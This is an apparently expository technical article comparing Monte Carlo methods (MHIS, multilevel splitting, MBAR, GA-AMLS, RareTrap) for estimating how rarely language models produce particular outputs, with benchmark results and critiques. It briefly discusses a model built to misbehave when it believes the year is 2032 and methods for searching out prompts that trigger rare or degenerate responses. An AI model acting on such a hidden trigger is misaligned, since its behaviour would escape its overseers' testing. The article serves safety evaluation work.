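Larger moves can get a walk across a barrier that single-token changes rarely cross. Suppose the target logit is 13.8T higher whenever the last two tokens of a 30-token prompt match, and 100 tokens are equally likely at each position. A walk that changes one token at a time has to break the match before it can reach another matching pair, which takes about 300,000 steps on average. If one step in 30 replaced both tokens of a matching pair with two copies of another token, the walk would need about 30 steps. The reverse move is equally likely, so detailed balance still holds.

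This works because we know which tokens belong together. If we instead chose two positions at random and drew both tokens from p, the walk would need about 435 million steps to find A and B, because the chance of picking the right two positions is 1 in 435 and the chance of drawing both tokens is one in a million.

A language model can propose changes that fit together. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use such proposals in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* to study TinyStories, a small model trained on children's stories. They keep the prompt fixed and run the walk over possible completions. At each step, they cut the completion at a random point, generate a new ending with the model, and accept or reject the result.

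The same move could work for prompts if p were a language model, which Wu and Hilton suggest as an extension beyond independent tokens. For prompts of fixed length, with the cut point chosen uniformly, the probabilities of the old and new endings cancel, and the acceptance ratio becomes exp([Mₜ(x′) − Mₜ(x)]/T). The new text would be as realistic as other samples from p, but the move doesn't use any information about the target event when proposing it. In the two-token example, a walk using only this move would need at least about a million steps on average to find the pair, because p produces it about once in a million samples, whereas the gradient-based walk needs 30,000 steps.

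A better proposal would use a language model to rewrite the prompt so that the target event becomes more likely. For Hilton's model that misbehaves when it believes the year is 2032, a single rewrite could change the dates and the president's name together. Computing the acceptance ratio then requires the probabilities of both the rewrite and the reverse rewrite. If the language model reasons before it answers, many chains of reasoning can lead to the same text, and each probability must be summed over all of them.

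In *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026), a model rewrites computer code, and different chains of reasoning can lead to the same program. If 1,000 chains, each with probability 10⁻⁴, lead to the same program, the program's probability is 0.1, and using only the chain that occurred would understate it by a factor of 1,000. The paper approximates the sum over all chains and uses it in its importance weights. Unlike an inaccurate gradient, an error in this approximation could change the stationary distribution of a Metropolis-Hastings walk, so that the samples would no longer follow q.

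## How accurate the estimates have been on small transformers

The Gaussian logit and the two-token trigger are invented examples. Wu and Hilton (ICLR 2025) tested MHIS on real transformers by comparing its estimates with measured probabilities. Their three small language models had 1, 2 and 4 layers, were trained on web text and Python code, and represented each token as a list of 512 numbers.

Wu and Hilton measured token probabilities using 2³² naive draws for each combination of model and input distribution. They then randomly picked target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, usually 256 per combination. Each method used about 2¹⁶ model calls per target, excluding MHIS's burn-in.

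The selection slightly distorts the measured probabilities at the bottom of the range. A token that should appear twice in 2³² draws has about a 5% chance of appearing five times or more, which would put it in the test with a measured probability at least 2.5 times its true one. Tokens just above the cut-off can also drop out by chance. The rarest targets therefore look more common than they are, and a correct estimate for them looks too low. This matters little because the methods' errors are much larger.

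### The Itakura-Saito loss

The ordinary difference between an estimate and the truth is a poor measure when probabilities span four orders of magnitude. A tenfold overestimate of 10⁻⁹ is off by 9 × 10⁻⁹, while an error of just 1% at 10⁻⁵ is off by 10⁻⁷. Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura-Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio u of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = u − ln u − 1.

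The loss is 0 when the estimate is exactly right. If the estimate is ten times too low, u is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. If it is ten times too high, u is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. So a tenfold underestimate costs almost five times as much as a tenfold overestimate. For hundredfold errors the losses are 94.4 and 3.6. (A footnote in ARC's *Low probability estimation in language models*, a summary of the experiment, has the ratio upside down, which would make overestimates the costlier error.)

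The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so someone unsure of the true probability minimises their expected loss by reporting the average of the values they consider possible, weighted by how likely each seems. If 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ seem equally likely, the best report is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. In ratio terms this is much closer to the higher value, as expected from a loss that penalises underestimates more heavily.

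### The affine correction

The loss is infinite for an estimate of 0, and according to ARC the methods often returned 0. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton therefore replaced every estimate x by

a × xᶜ + b.

The values of a, b and c were chosen to minimize the loss, separately for each method, model and input distribution. Each token was scored using values fitted to the other tokens (leave-one-out cross-validation). A positive b turns every zero estimate into b.

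The correction also provides a baseline, because setting a = 0 makes every estimate the same constant. The best constant under this loss is the average of the true probabilities. For targets spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, this average is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and the loss is about 2.4. The best constant in the experiment scored slightly worse, about 2.5 to 2.6. ARC treats this as the score of naive sampling, because nearly all of naive sampling's estimates would be 0 and the correction would turn them into b. This is a fair approximation, since with 65,536 draws and evenly spread targets, only about 6% of tokens would be sampled at least once.

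### The scores

The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions. QLD is the method that extrapolates from activations.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Best constant | about 2.5–2.6 | about 2.5–2.6 | about 2.5–2.6 |

MHIS scored 35% to 42% below the constant. Its score on the largest model was 1.48, which a method would also get if its estimates were all 3.8 times too low or all 11 times too high. Wu and Hilton also tested a simple baseline that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target logit and the highest logit. ARC describes this baseline as barely better than the constant.

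Accuracy varied widely between input distributions, which the averages don't show. On the 4-layer model, MHIS scored 0.55 on icl prompts, which corresponds to estimates 2.4 times too low or 3.6 times too high. On Spanish prompts it scored 2.19, not much better than a constant. This spread is wider than any gap between methods in the table, so the difference between 1.65 and 1.70 on the 2-layer model should not count as evidence that MHIS is better there.

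Wu and Hilton also report the squared error of the logarithm, which treats over- and underestimates alike. For MHIS it was 2.81. The square root is 1.68, which means a typical error of a factor of about 5.3 if the logarithm is natural, or 47 if it is base 10. For evenly spread targets, the best constant estimate has a squared error of 7.1 with natural logarithms and 1.3 in base 10. The logarithm must be natural, because the correction can always fall back on a constant, so the corrected MHIS estimates can hardly have scored as badly as 2.81 if a constant scored 1.3. A constant is then typically off by a factor of about 14, compared with about 5 for MHIS.

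MHIS estimates were usually accurate enough to distinguish a token with probability 10⁻⁶ from one with probability 10⁻⁸, but only after a correction that used the known probabilities of similar tokens.

### Why MHIS did better than ITGIS on the largest model

ITGIS had the lowest loss on the 1-layer model and MHIS on the 4-layer model. ARC believes that larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and more likely to behave in ways that depend on interactions between tokens. This would favour MHIS over ITGIS, but the experiment did not test this explanation. A direct test would measure how well a sum of separate contributions from each position predicts the target logit, and check whether MHIS improves on ITGIS most where that prediction is worst.

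Most of the change comes from ITGIS getting worse. Its loss rose from 1.37 to 1.92 between the smallest and the largest model, while MHIS's loss fell only from 1.55 to 1.48. The comparison also includes only one model of each size.

A later rerun offers some support for the explanation. Parulekar and Liu applied both methods to the same models and input distributions, using the temperatures Wu and Hilton had chosen, and scored the uncorrected estimates with a loss they defined themselves. MHIS had the lower loss on two of the eight distributions with the 1-layer model, two with the 2-layer model, and six with the 4-layer model. The reversal was sharpest on icl prompts, where the loss of ITGIS rose from 38 and 26 on the 1-layer and 2-layer models to 940 on the 4-layer model, while that of MHIS fell from 219 and 97 to 39. Continuing an icl pattern requires the model to combine tokens from different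 places in the prompt, so if the explanation is right, separate tilts should fail there first. But this pattern comes from one distribution, and other differences between the models could also produce it.

### Errors that the correction removes

The affine correction makes it possible to compare methods that return 0, but it also removes two kinds of error that would matter to anyone using MHIS.

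A method can score well even if it returns 0 for the rarest targets. If a method were exactly right for every target above 10⁻⁸ and returned 0 for every target below it, it would miss a quarter of the targets, assuming they are evenly spread. With b = 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is close to the average probability of the missed targets, the loss on each of them would be about 0.2. The average loss over all targets would then be below 0.06, far better than any score in the table. A safety tester who used this method on a single behaviour with probability below 10⁻⁸ would still get an estimate of 0.

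The correction also removes any bias that is the same for all tokens. In the two-token example, slow mixing made the MHIS estimate about 15 times too low on average. If MHIS underestimated every target by exactly this factor, setting a = 15 would make every estimate exactly right. The published scores therefore give little information about the bias that slow mixing or a short burn-in would cause. They mainly measure how well the estimates distinguish common targets from rarer ones.

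Outside a benchmark, nobody knows the probabilities needed for the fit. This is Parulekar and Liu's main objection, because the method is supposed to estimate such probabilities. A developer could fit the correction on more common behaviours, as Wu and Hilton did when tuning T. This might give reasonable values for a and c, but it would provide little information about b, which has to represent the typical probability of behaviours too rare for the walks to find.

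### Scoring without the correction

Parulekar and Liu replaced the Itakura-Saito loss with one that stays finite at 0. They add up a penalty along the number line between the true probability μ and the estimate:

loss = μ^(α−2) × ∫ (t − μ) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from μ to the estimate.

The factor (t + ε)^(−α) is largest near 0, so the penalty grows quickly as an underestimate approaches 0. The small shift ε keeps the penalty finite at 0. The exponent α determines how much larger the penalty is for underestimates than for overestimates. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about equal, and at α = 2 with ε = 0 the formula is exactly the Itakura-Saito loss. The factor in front makes the penalty for a given relative error about the same at every μ, except when the estimate is near or below ε.

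The table shows what the formula gives for a token with probability 10⁻⁶, using the shifts from the paper's main comparison (3.5 × 10⁻¹² for α = 1.5 and 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ for α = 2).

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |
| 0 | about 1,070 | about 3 million |

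The next table gives the average losses for the 1-, 2- and 4-layer models, in that order. The last row shows results for Parulekar and Liu's own estimator, which approaches the rare event in stages within the model's activations.

| Method | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 7.9, 2,017, 857 |
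| Staged estimator | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

Without the correction, both methods that search over inputs come last, whereas in Wu and Hilton's scoring both were ahead of QLD on every model. Besides removing the correction, Parulekar and Liu fixed a mistake in the public QLD code, which had treated some valid points near a boundary as violations. They say the fix improved QLD's results, so it may explain part of the reversal.

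The ranking of the other two methods depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized. The staged estimator leads when both kinds of error are penalized equally, although its lead on the 2-layer model is so small that Parulekar and Liu call it a tie. QLD leads on all three models at α = 2 because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and so avoids the heaviest penalties. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risks and 1.5 for a neutral comparison of methods. MHIS trails both methods by a wide margin under either penalty.

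### How often MHIS returns zero

Parulekar and Liu report that MHIS and ITGIS frequently return 0 for the rarest targets. They mark these cases with crosses at the bottom of their plots but don't give the fraction of estimates that were 0.

The average losses at α = 2 confirm that some estimates are far too low. No estimate can exceed 1, so even the worst overestimate of a probability of 10⁻⁹ has a loss of only about 20. Almost all of the MHIS loss of roughly 300,000 must therefore come from severe underestimates, but the averages do not show how many there are. A single estimate of 0 for a token with probability 10⁻⁵ has a loss of about 30 million, which adds 118,000 to the average over 256 tokens. Two or three such estimates per distribution could explain the MHIS score, and so could a much larger number of zeros for rarer tokens.

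The size of the penalty also depends partly on the choice of ε. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, QLD and the staged estimator mostly kept their order, but the losses of MHIS and ITGIS fell steeply as ε grew. The loss of 380 for MHIS therefore partly reflects the choice of ε, though some of its uncorrected estimates are still wrong by many orders of magnitude.

It is also unknown whether a second MHIS run would repeat a zero estimate. Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimates five times for each of 264 targets, but only with QLD and their own estimator. Both gave almost the same answer each time, with a typical spread of at most a quarter (0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). Their errors are therefore specific to each token, and averaging more runs would not remove them. MHIS ran only once per token. Its results could vary much more, because in the two-token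 example they depended on how many of the 32 walks happened to find the pair. A few more runs would remove many of the zeros if they are bad luck, but more runs of the same length would also return 0 if the walks can hardly ever reach the triggers.

### What an estimate costs

On the 2-layer model, Parulekar and Liu measured a median time of 132 seconds per target for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS, 408 for the staged estimator and 1.3 for QLD. The QLD figure leaves out the initial sampling of activations, which all the targets of a distribution can share.

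Each naive draw from p shows which token ranks highest, so it counts towards the estimates for all tokens at once, whereas MHIS needs separate walks for each target. For 256 targets, MHIS takes about 25 million steps, which require roughly as much computation as 75 million naive draws. With that many draws, a token with probability 10⁻⁷ would get 7.5 hits on average and a typical relative error of 36%, much better than a factor of 5. Naive sampling would therefore have been more accurate for the more common targets in the benchmark if the budget had covered all the targets together. This advantage does not apply to the intended use of MHIS, where a tester wants the probability of one particular behaviour.

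### Delayed acceptance and the test on GPT-2

In a 2026 AAAI workshop poster, *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tried delayed acceptance in MHIS. Their version screens each proposed token with a fast gradient-based test. Only proposals that pass are run through the full model and then accepted or rejected as usual.

The second stage has to account for the first. Suppose proposals are equally likely in both directions and the new prompt is 0.1 times as probable under q as the old one, but the fast test estimates the ratio as 0.2. The proposal passes the fast test with probability 0.2, so the second stage should accept it with probability 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, for an overall probability of 0.1. If the second stage used the full ratio of 0.1 instead, the walk would move with probability 0.02, and the long-run ratio between the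 two prompts would be wrong by a factor of five. For the second stage, Cao and colleagues mention only the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance ratio, so whether their walk still follows q depends on how their code calculates it.

The sampler was tested with and without delayed acceptance on 350 known probabilities. Delayed acceptance reduced the runtime by 16.4% on the 1-layer model and also saved time on the 2- and 4-layer models. The two versions had comparable mean squared error. If this error was calculated on the probabilities themselves, it is weak evidence of equal accuracy for rare tokens, because the most common tokens dominate the average. A 10% error on a probability of 10⁻⁵ contributes about 12,000 times as much as a tenfold overestimate of a probability of 10⁻⁹.

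A 16.4% saving in time allows about 20% more steps in the same time, which reduces the random error by about 9%. The saving may be limited partly because the MHIS proposal already follows the gradient at the current prompt, leaving few proposals for a test based on the same gradient to reject. Delayed acceptance also cannot make a walk mix faster per step. When both stages are calculated correctly, it accepts each proposal with at most the probability that the ordinary algorithm would, so its only benefit is that rejections take less computation.

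Cao and colleagues then applied both versions to GPT-2, which is larger than the three test models. Both gave estimates that were far from the true values and tended to be too low. Cao and colleagues speculate that 2¹⁶ model calls leave only tiny effective sample sizes for probabilities near 10⁻⁹, and that the walks rarely visit the prompts that matter, but they give no effective sample sizes or visit counts to support this. A poorly chosen temperature or a burn-in too short for a larger model could also make the estimates too low.

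The apparent conflict between the GPT-2 failure and Wu and Hilton's trend, in which MHIS held up well as models grew, may come from different scoring standards. Wu and Hilton scored estimates after an affine correction, while the GPT-2 estimates were uncorrected. Fitting such a correction to the GPT-2 estimates would remove any underestimation common to all tokens and might bring their scores close to those of the small models. The raw MHIS estimates on the small models may also have been less accurate than the corrected scores suggest.

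Cao and colleagues also mention a multiple-try variant but give no results for it. In this variant, the program draws several candidates at each step, picks one with probability proportional to its weight, and compares the whole set with a second set drawn from around the chosen candidate. Each step needs several times as many model calls, but a graphics processor can run them in parallel. The program can choose the best of several replacement tokens this way, but that would not help in the two-token example, where neither token affects the logit until the other is in place.

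ARC acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten both MHIS and ITGIS. It did not implement them because it was more interested in methods that extrapolate from activations, so the scores do not show the best that sampling over inputs could achieve.

### Burn-in and mixing were not tested separately

None of these experiments shows how much of the error comes from the walk. Wu and Hilton reported results for a single schedule of burn-in and recorded steps. Cao and colleagues kept the number of model calls fixed. Parulekar and Liu published acceptance rates and autocorrelations for their own estimator but not for MHIS. A low MHIS estimate on these benchmarks could therefore be due to early prompts left in the sample, a region the walks did not reach, or a badly chosen temperature.

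The benchmark would make it fairly easy to tell these causes apart. Running the same targets with burn-ins of 0, 1,024 and 10,000 steps, and the same number of recorded steps, would show how much the early prompts affect the estimates. The 2³² draws behind the ground truth contain several triggering prompts for every target, so half of the walks could start from those and the rest from prompts drawn from p. If the two halves gave similar estimates, slow mixing between the known triggers and ordinary prompts would be an unlikely cause of the error. Each target takes 132 seconds on the 2-layer model, so walks ten times as long would take about 22 minutes per target.

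## Approaching the rare region in stages

MHIS uses a single tilt, which in the Gaussian example has to stop about half way to the event. Staged methods instead place a series of intermediate distributions between p and the rare region, each close to its neighbours, and estimate how the probabilities change from one to the next.

Short jumps make the normalising constant much easier to estimate. Suppose we number the distributions, starting with p as number 0, and write Tₖ and Zₖ for the temperature and normalising constant of number k. (For p itself, 1/T is 0 and Z is 1.) Then

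Zₖ₊₁/Zₖ = E over qₖ of exp(Mₜ/Tₖ₊₁ − Mₜ/Tₖ).

Multiplying these ratios gives Z for the strongest tilt. In the Gaussian example, a single jump from p to a shift of 4.75 leaves an effective sample size of about 0.00001 out of 65,536. With five jumps of 0.95 instead, the effective sample size for each jump is about 41% of the samples used. Dividing 65,536 independent samples equally among the six distributions gives an error of about 3% for an event with probability 10⁻⁶, compared with 7% for the best single tilt. For an event with probability 10⁻⁹, seven distributions give an error of about 4%, compared with 25%.

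Short jumps between tilts also require less burn-in than starting each walk from p, because a walk that has settled at one tilt is already close to typical for the next. At weak tilts, the walk can still move between regions that a strong tilt would separate.

### Pooling walks at several tilts

Dorman and colleagues applied this approach to a TinyStories model with about 8 million parameters. Their walks run over completions, not inputs, so the randomness is in the model's sampling. The fixed prompt is the opening of a story about a rhinoceros and breaks off in the middle of that word. They asked how often the model continues with 100 tokens that are unusually hard to read, according to an index based on word and sentence length. They also studied completions whose total probability under the model is unusually high or low.

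Each step regenerates the text after a random cut. If φ is the quantity of interest, φ′ is its value for the new text, and λ sets the strength of the tilt, the program accepts the new text with probability min(1, exp(−λ(φ′ − φ))). In the notation of MHIS, −λ corresponds to 1/T. The beginning of a completion rarely changes, because few cuts fall that early and those that do discard most of the text that made φ extreme. The replacement is then usually ordinary, and the program rejects it.

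Dorman and colleagues ran ten tilts of increasing strength towards each end of the scale, with 40,000 steps per tilt. Each tilt started from the previous one's final completion, a procedure known as annealing. They discarded the first 10% of each run as burn-in and dropped every tilt whose Gelman-Rubin value was 1.1 or more. Their formula for this statistic has no square root, so the limit corresponds to about 1.05 on the usual scale, which is still looser than the 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend.

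The next step is to combine the samples from all the tilts. Dorman and colleagues used the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), a method from computational chemistry that treats the pooled samples as draws from one mixture of all the tilted distributions. If we used it for MHIS, with nₖ samples at temperature Tₖ, the weight of a prompt would be

w(x) = 1 / (sum over k of nₖ × exp(Mₜ(x)/Tₖ) / Zₖ).

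The constants in this formula follow from the weights:

Zₖ = sum over all pooled samples of w(x) × exp(Mₜ(x)/Tₖ).

Since each formula needs the other's result, the program starts with a guess and repeats both until the numbers stop changing. The estimate is then the sum of the weights over samples that show the event, divided by the sum over all samples. (Dorman and colleagues print the mixture share of tilt k as 1/Nₖ, where Nₖ is its number of samples. This is probably a slip, because their formula for the overlap between tilts uses Nₖ.)

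MBAR largely avoids the harmonic-mean problem if the pool includes samples drawn directly from p. With n₀ such samples, the sum in the first formula is at least n₀, so no weight can exceed 1/n₀. Dorman and colleagues added 200,000 direct samples for this purpose. Neighbouring tilts must still overlap, since otherwise the samples don't determine the ratio of their constants. To check this, they calculated the probability that a completion drawn at one tilt would belong to another, judging only by its φ value. They required this probability to be at least 0.03 for neighbouring tilts.

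The MBAR estimate is consistent, so it approaches the true probability as the walks get longer. It is biased for finite walks, because it is a ratio and because the walks only approximately follow their tilted distributions.

Dorman and colleagues computed confidence intervals with the bootstrap. They resampled whole walks with replacement 100 times, repeated the entire calculation on each resample, and took the range that covered roughly the middle 96% of the results. Resampling whole walks preserves the correlation within each one. However, judging by the sample totals, there were only about ten walks in each direction, and resampling can't add text that none of them reached.

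The pooled estimates extend to probabilities orders of magnitude below what direct sampling could detect with the same number of generated tokens. No direct measurements exist at those probabilities, so Dorman and colleagues checked the estimates by comparing the full runs with runs half as long. Most estimates changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly 100% of their final value. Dorman and colleagues conclude that tail estimates might still change substantially with more steps but probably have the right order of magnitude. The claim about order of magnitude is optimistic for any estimate that was close to 0 at half length, because the walks had only just begun to find text in that part of the tail.

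These changes were about as large as the half-widths of the confidence intervals, or slightly smaller. Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend running longer walks rather than more walks, because longer walks reduce bias as well as random error. They also tried four other prompts, with 20,000 steps per tilt. The tilted walks nearly always reached further into the tails than direct sampling did. For one prompt, though, direct sampling reached further at the low end, so a set of tilts that suits one prompt may not suit another.

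### Letting the walks swap tilts

An annealed walk never returns to a weaker tilt. Dorman and colleagues found that walks with a strong tilt towards difficult text often got stuck in long repetitions of one syllable. They suggested parallel tempering but did not run it.

Parallel tempering runs walks at all the tilts simultaneously and sometimes proposes that two of them exchange their current states. For MHIS walks at temperatures T₁ and T₂, with current prompts x₁ and x₂, the acceptance probability would be

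min(1, exp[(1/T₁ − 1/T₂) × (Mₜ(x₂) − Mₜ(x₁))]).

Suppose T₁ = 1 and T₂ = 2. If the prompt at T₁ has a target logit of 6 and the one at T₂ has a logit of 4, the program accepts the swap with probability exp(0.5 × −2), or 37%. If the prompt at T₂ has the higher logit, it always accepts. After a swap, the walk at the weaker tilt (T₂) can change a prompt that was stuck at the stronger tilt, while the walk at the stronger tilt continues from a different prompt. The rule satisfies detailed balance for the whole set of walks, so each tilt keeps its own stationary distribution. A swap requires no extra model calls because both logits are already known, but the walks have to divide the available model calls between them.

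Swapping would barely help with the earlier two-token trigger, because a walk at any tilt would still take at least 30,000 steps on average to reach the pair.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting uses thresholds instead of tilts. It needs a score s(x) that is at least 0 exactly when the event occurs. For a target token, a natural choice is the margin, which is the target logit minus the highest competing logit. Unlike the target logit alone, the margin takes the competing tokens into account. For increasing levels L₁, L₂ and so on, ending at 0, the probability of the event is a product:

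Pr[s ≥ 0] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the last level before 0].

A probability of 10⁻⁶ can be split into six factors of 0.1. If the score has a normal distribution, the six levels lie 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 independent samples per level, about 1,000 pass each level, so each factor has an error of 3% and the product has an error of about 7%. Naive sampling with the same 60,000 samples would produce an average of 0.06 hits.

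The first factor comes from naive sampling. For the second, we need samples from p restricted to prompts with s ≥ L₁. The 1,000 prompts that passed L₁ already follow this distribution, so the program draws from them with replacement until it has 10,000 again. It then applies several Metropolis-Hastings steps to each copy, using the acceptance ratio for p but rejecting every proposal that scores below L₁. It repeats this process at each level until it reaches the final level, 0.

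This solves two problems that MHIS has to handle separately. The product of the factors is the normalising constant of p restricted to the event, so the program doesn't have to estimate that constant from importance weights. The survivors also start the next level in the right region with the right distribution, so they need no burn-in.

But the copies are correlated. Ten copies of one prompt contain no more information than the original until the Metropolis-Hastings steps have made them different. Even after many steps, copies with a common ancestor may remain in the same family of prompts. Suppose most of the event's probability comes from a family that makes up one in 20,000 prompts under p. With 10,000 initial samples, 61% of runs begin with no prompts from this family. The estimate in those runs will be too low unless a later step reaches the family.

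The product is unbiased however slowly the walks mix, provided that the levels are fixed in advance, the initial samples come from p, and the steps preserve each restricted distribution. If the steps never change anything, for example, the average result is the fraction of the initial 10,000 prompts that trigger the event, as in naive sampling. But slow mixing increases the variance, so most runs give estimates that are too low and a few give estimates that are far too high.

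Nobody knows good levels beforehand, so adaptive multilevel splitting sets each level from the current scores, for instance at the value that the top tenth exceed. This can bias the estimate, because the same samples determine both the level and the fraction that passes it. One way to remove the bias is to rerun the method with fresh samples and the levels from the first run. Engineers call this approach subset simulation. Weighted ensemble sampling is a related method in which copies can have unequal weights.

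### Image classifiers

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied adaptive splitting with Metropolis-Hastings steps to testing neural networks. They estimated, for example, how likely a small random change to an image is to change a classifier's label. Their score was the highest logit of any other label minus the logit of the original label, and each Metropolis-Hastings step proposed a small random change to the pixels.

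They usually ran 10,000 copies, kept the top tenth at each level, and took up to 1,000 steps per copy. That is up to 10 million network evaluations per level, about 150 times the entire nominal MHIS budget, but the networks were small. For one network, which predicted whether two cars would collide, exact verification had shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could be violated. Splitting found a violation of all 172 in runs of about 3 seconds. Naive sampling missed eight, despite using 10 billion draws and about 3 minutes per property. Both methods returned 0 for all 328 properties that cannot be violated.

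On two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimates closely matched naive sampling when the event was common enough to compare them. The number of steps mattered more for rarer events and had to be larger for CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many input values. For a classifier with about 2 million parameters, Webb and colleagues used only 300 copies, and the estimates again agreed with naive sampling. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes instead of about an hour.

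According to Webb and colleagues, adaptive splitting is unbiased if sampling at each level is perfect and the score has a continuous distribution. Their random walks only approximate perfect sampling. Theory predicts that keeping a larger fraction of samples at each level lowers the variance, but they found that it introduced a bias, so they settled on a tenth as a compromise.

The adaptive method could run forever if the event were impossible. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and return 0 when the running product falls below a chosen limit. In one experiment this limit was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, a probability too small to check directly. A positive estimate still proves that the event can happen, because the program has found an input that causes it.

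### Walking through activations

Unlike a pixel, a token can't change by a tiny amount. Parulekar and Liu avoid this difficulty by running the walk over activations inside the language model. In their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), each state consists of the 512 activations from which the model computes its logits. Computing logits from a state takes far less work than running the whole model on a prompt. The score is the target token's margin.

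GA-AMLS first runs the model on 65,536 prompts from p and records their activations. It rescales them so that the 512 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Then it assumes a simple formula π for their distribution, called the prior, and proposes moves of the form

u′ = u + h × (gradient of log π at u) + √(2h) × random noise.

Here u is the current list of rescaled activations and h sets the step size. The gradient pulls the walk towards typical activations, whereas in MHIS it pulls towards the target token. The rising levels steer the walk towards the rare region, because the program rejects every move that falls below the current level. It then applies the usual Metropolis-Hastings rule to the remaining moves.

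The default settings use 2,000 copies with 900 steps at each level. The first 126 steps are a burn-in to tune the step size h, which is a different purpose from that of the burn-in in MHIS. After each of these steps, the program multiplies h by exp(0.1 × (acceptance rate − 0.57)), aiming for an acceptance rate of 57%. At a rate of 80%, h grows by about 2% per step. After the burn-in, h stays fixed, because detailed balance would generally fail if h kept changing in response to the walk's history.

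The weak point is Parulekar and Liu's prior, which gives each coordinate a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. A coordinate exceeds 5 with probability 0.002 under this prior, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁷ under a standard normal distribution. The 65,536 recorded activations are too few to show which tail is right at probabilities near 10⁻⁹, so the estimate there depends heavily on the assumed distribution. In tuning runs, switching to a normal prior typically made the loss five times higher.

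The prior also treats the coordinates as independent, although the rescaling guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. GA-AMLS gave some estimates that were far too low on hexadecimal prompts, where its symmetric loss on the 2-layer model was 273, compared with 66 for QLD. Parulekar and Liu attribute these errors mainly to the tails of the prior. Their acceptance rates and autocorrelations suggest that slow mixing was not the main cause.

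Parulekar and Liu describe GA-AMLS as unbiased under the assumed prior and with exact sampling. Even then, it would estimate the tail probability under the prior, not under p. The pseudocode also draws the initial copies from the recorded activations, while all later moves follow the prior. The first factor is therefore estimated from real activations and the later ones from the prior, so their product is not exactly the tail probability under either distribution.

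The walk can also reach activations that no prompt produces, so a positive estimate from GA-AMLS does not prove that the event is possible, whereas a positive estimate from MHIS comes with a prompt that triggers it. An advantage of GA-AMLS is that it needs only samples from p, not the exact probability of each prompt. In principle, it could be used with realistic text for which MHIS has no convenient proposal.

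### Walking through a Gaussian space mapped to prompts

RareTrap, the method of Eshra and colleagues, also walks through a continuous space, but every point in it corresponds to an actual prompt. A point is a list of 200 independent numbers from the standard normal distribution. For each of the prompt's 40 positions, a fixed formula rotates and stretches this list into a vector in the embedding space of a small language model, the surrogate. The token with the nearest embedding fills that position. The resulting prompts are odd strings of tokens, but their distribution is explicit and easy to sample.

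Eshra and colleagues send each prompt to the model under test and score the response. The two events they study are responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that are almost entirely repetition. Since the score depends only on the response, the method needs no logits or gradients and works with commercial models.

RareTrap begins with 200 random prompts. If at least 20 of them trigger the event, it reports the fraction that did and stops. Otherwise it extends the sample to 1,000, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and runs a short Metropolis-Hastings walk from each to obtain 900 new samples for the next level. Each step first makes a small change to each of the 200 numbers and accepts or rejects each change under the normal distribution, which requires no model calls. RareTrap then queries the model once and keeps the new prompt only if its score is above the current level.

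For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with prompts built from the model's own embeddings, the first two levels were response lengths of 479 and 992 tokens, and each contributes a factor of 0.1 to the estimate. Of the 1,000 samples at the second level, 385 reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or 0.00385.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models on both events, but tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on long responses. The table gives some of the long-response results, all with prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B embeddings.

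| Model | Length threshold in tokens | Queries | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20,000 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20,000 | 1,900 | 0.072 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20,000 | 1,900 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20,000 | 2,800 | 0.0039 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 20,000 | 2,800 | 0.0013 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 20,000 | 3,700 | 0.00034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning effort | 6,000 | 3,700 | 0.00023 |

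These probabilities depend strongly on the surrogate. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimate is 0.0093 with Qwen's embeddings and 0.545 with Nemotron's own. The two commercial models sample their responses at random, so their estimates include randomness from both the prompt and the response. The walk remains valid if we treat the prompt and its response as one state.

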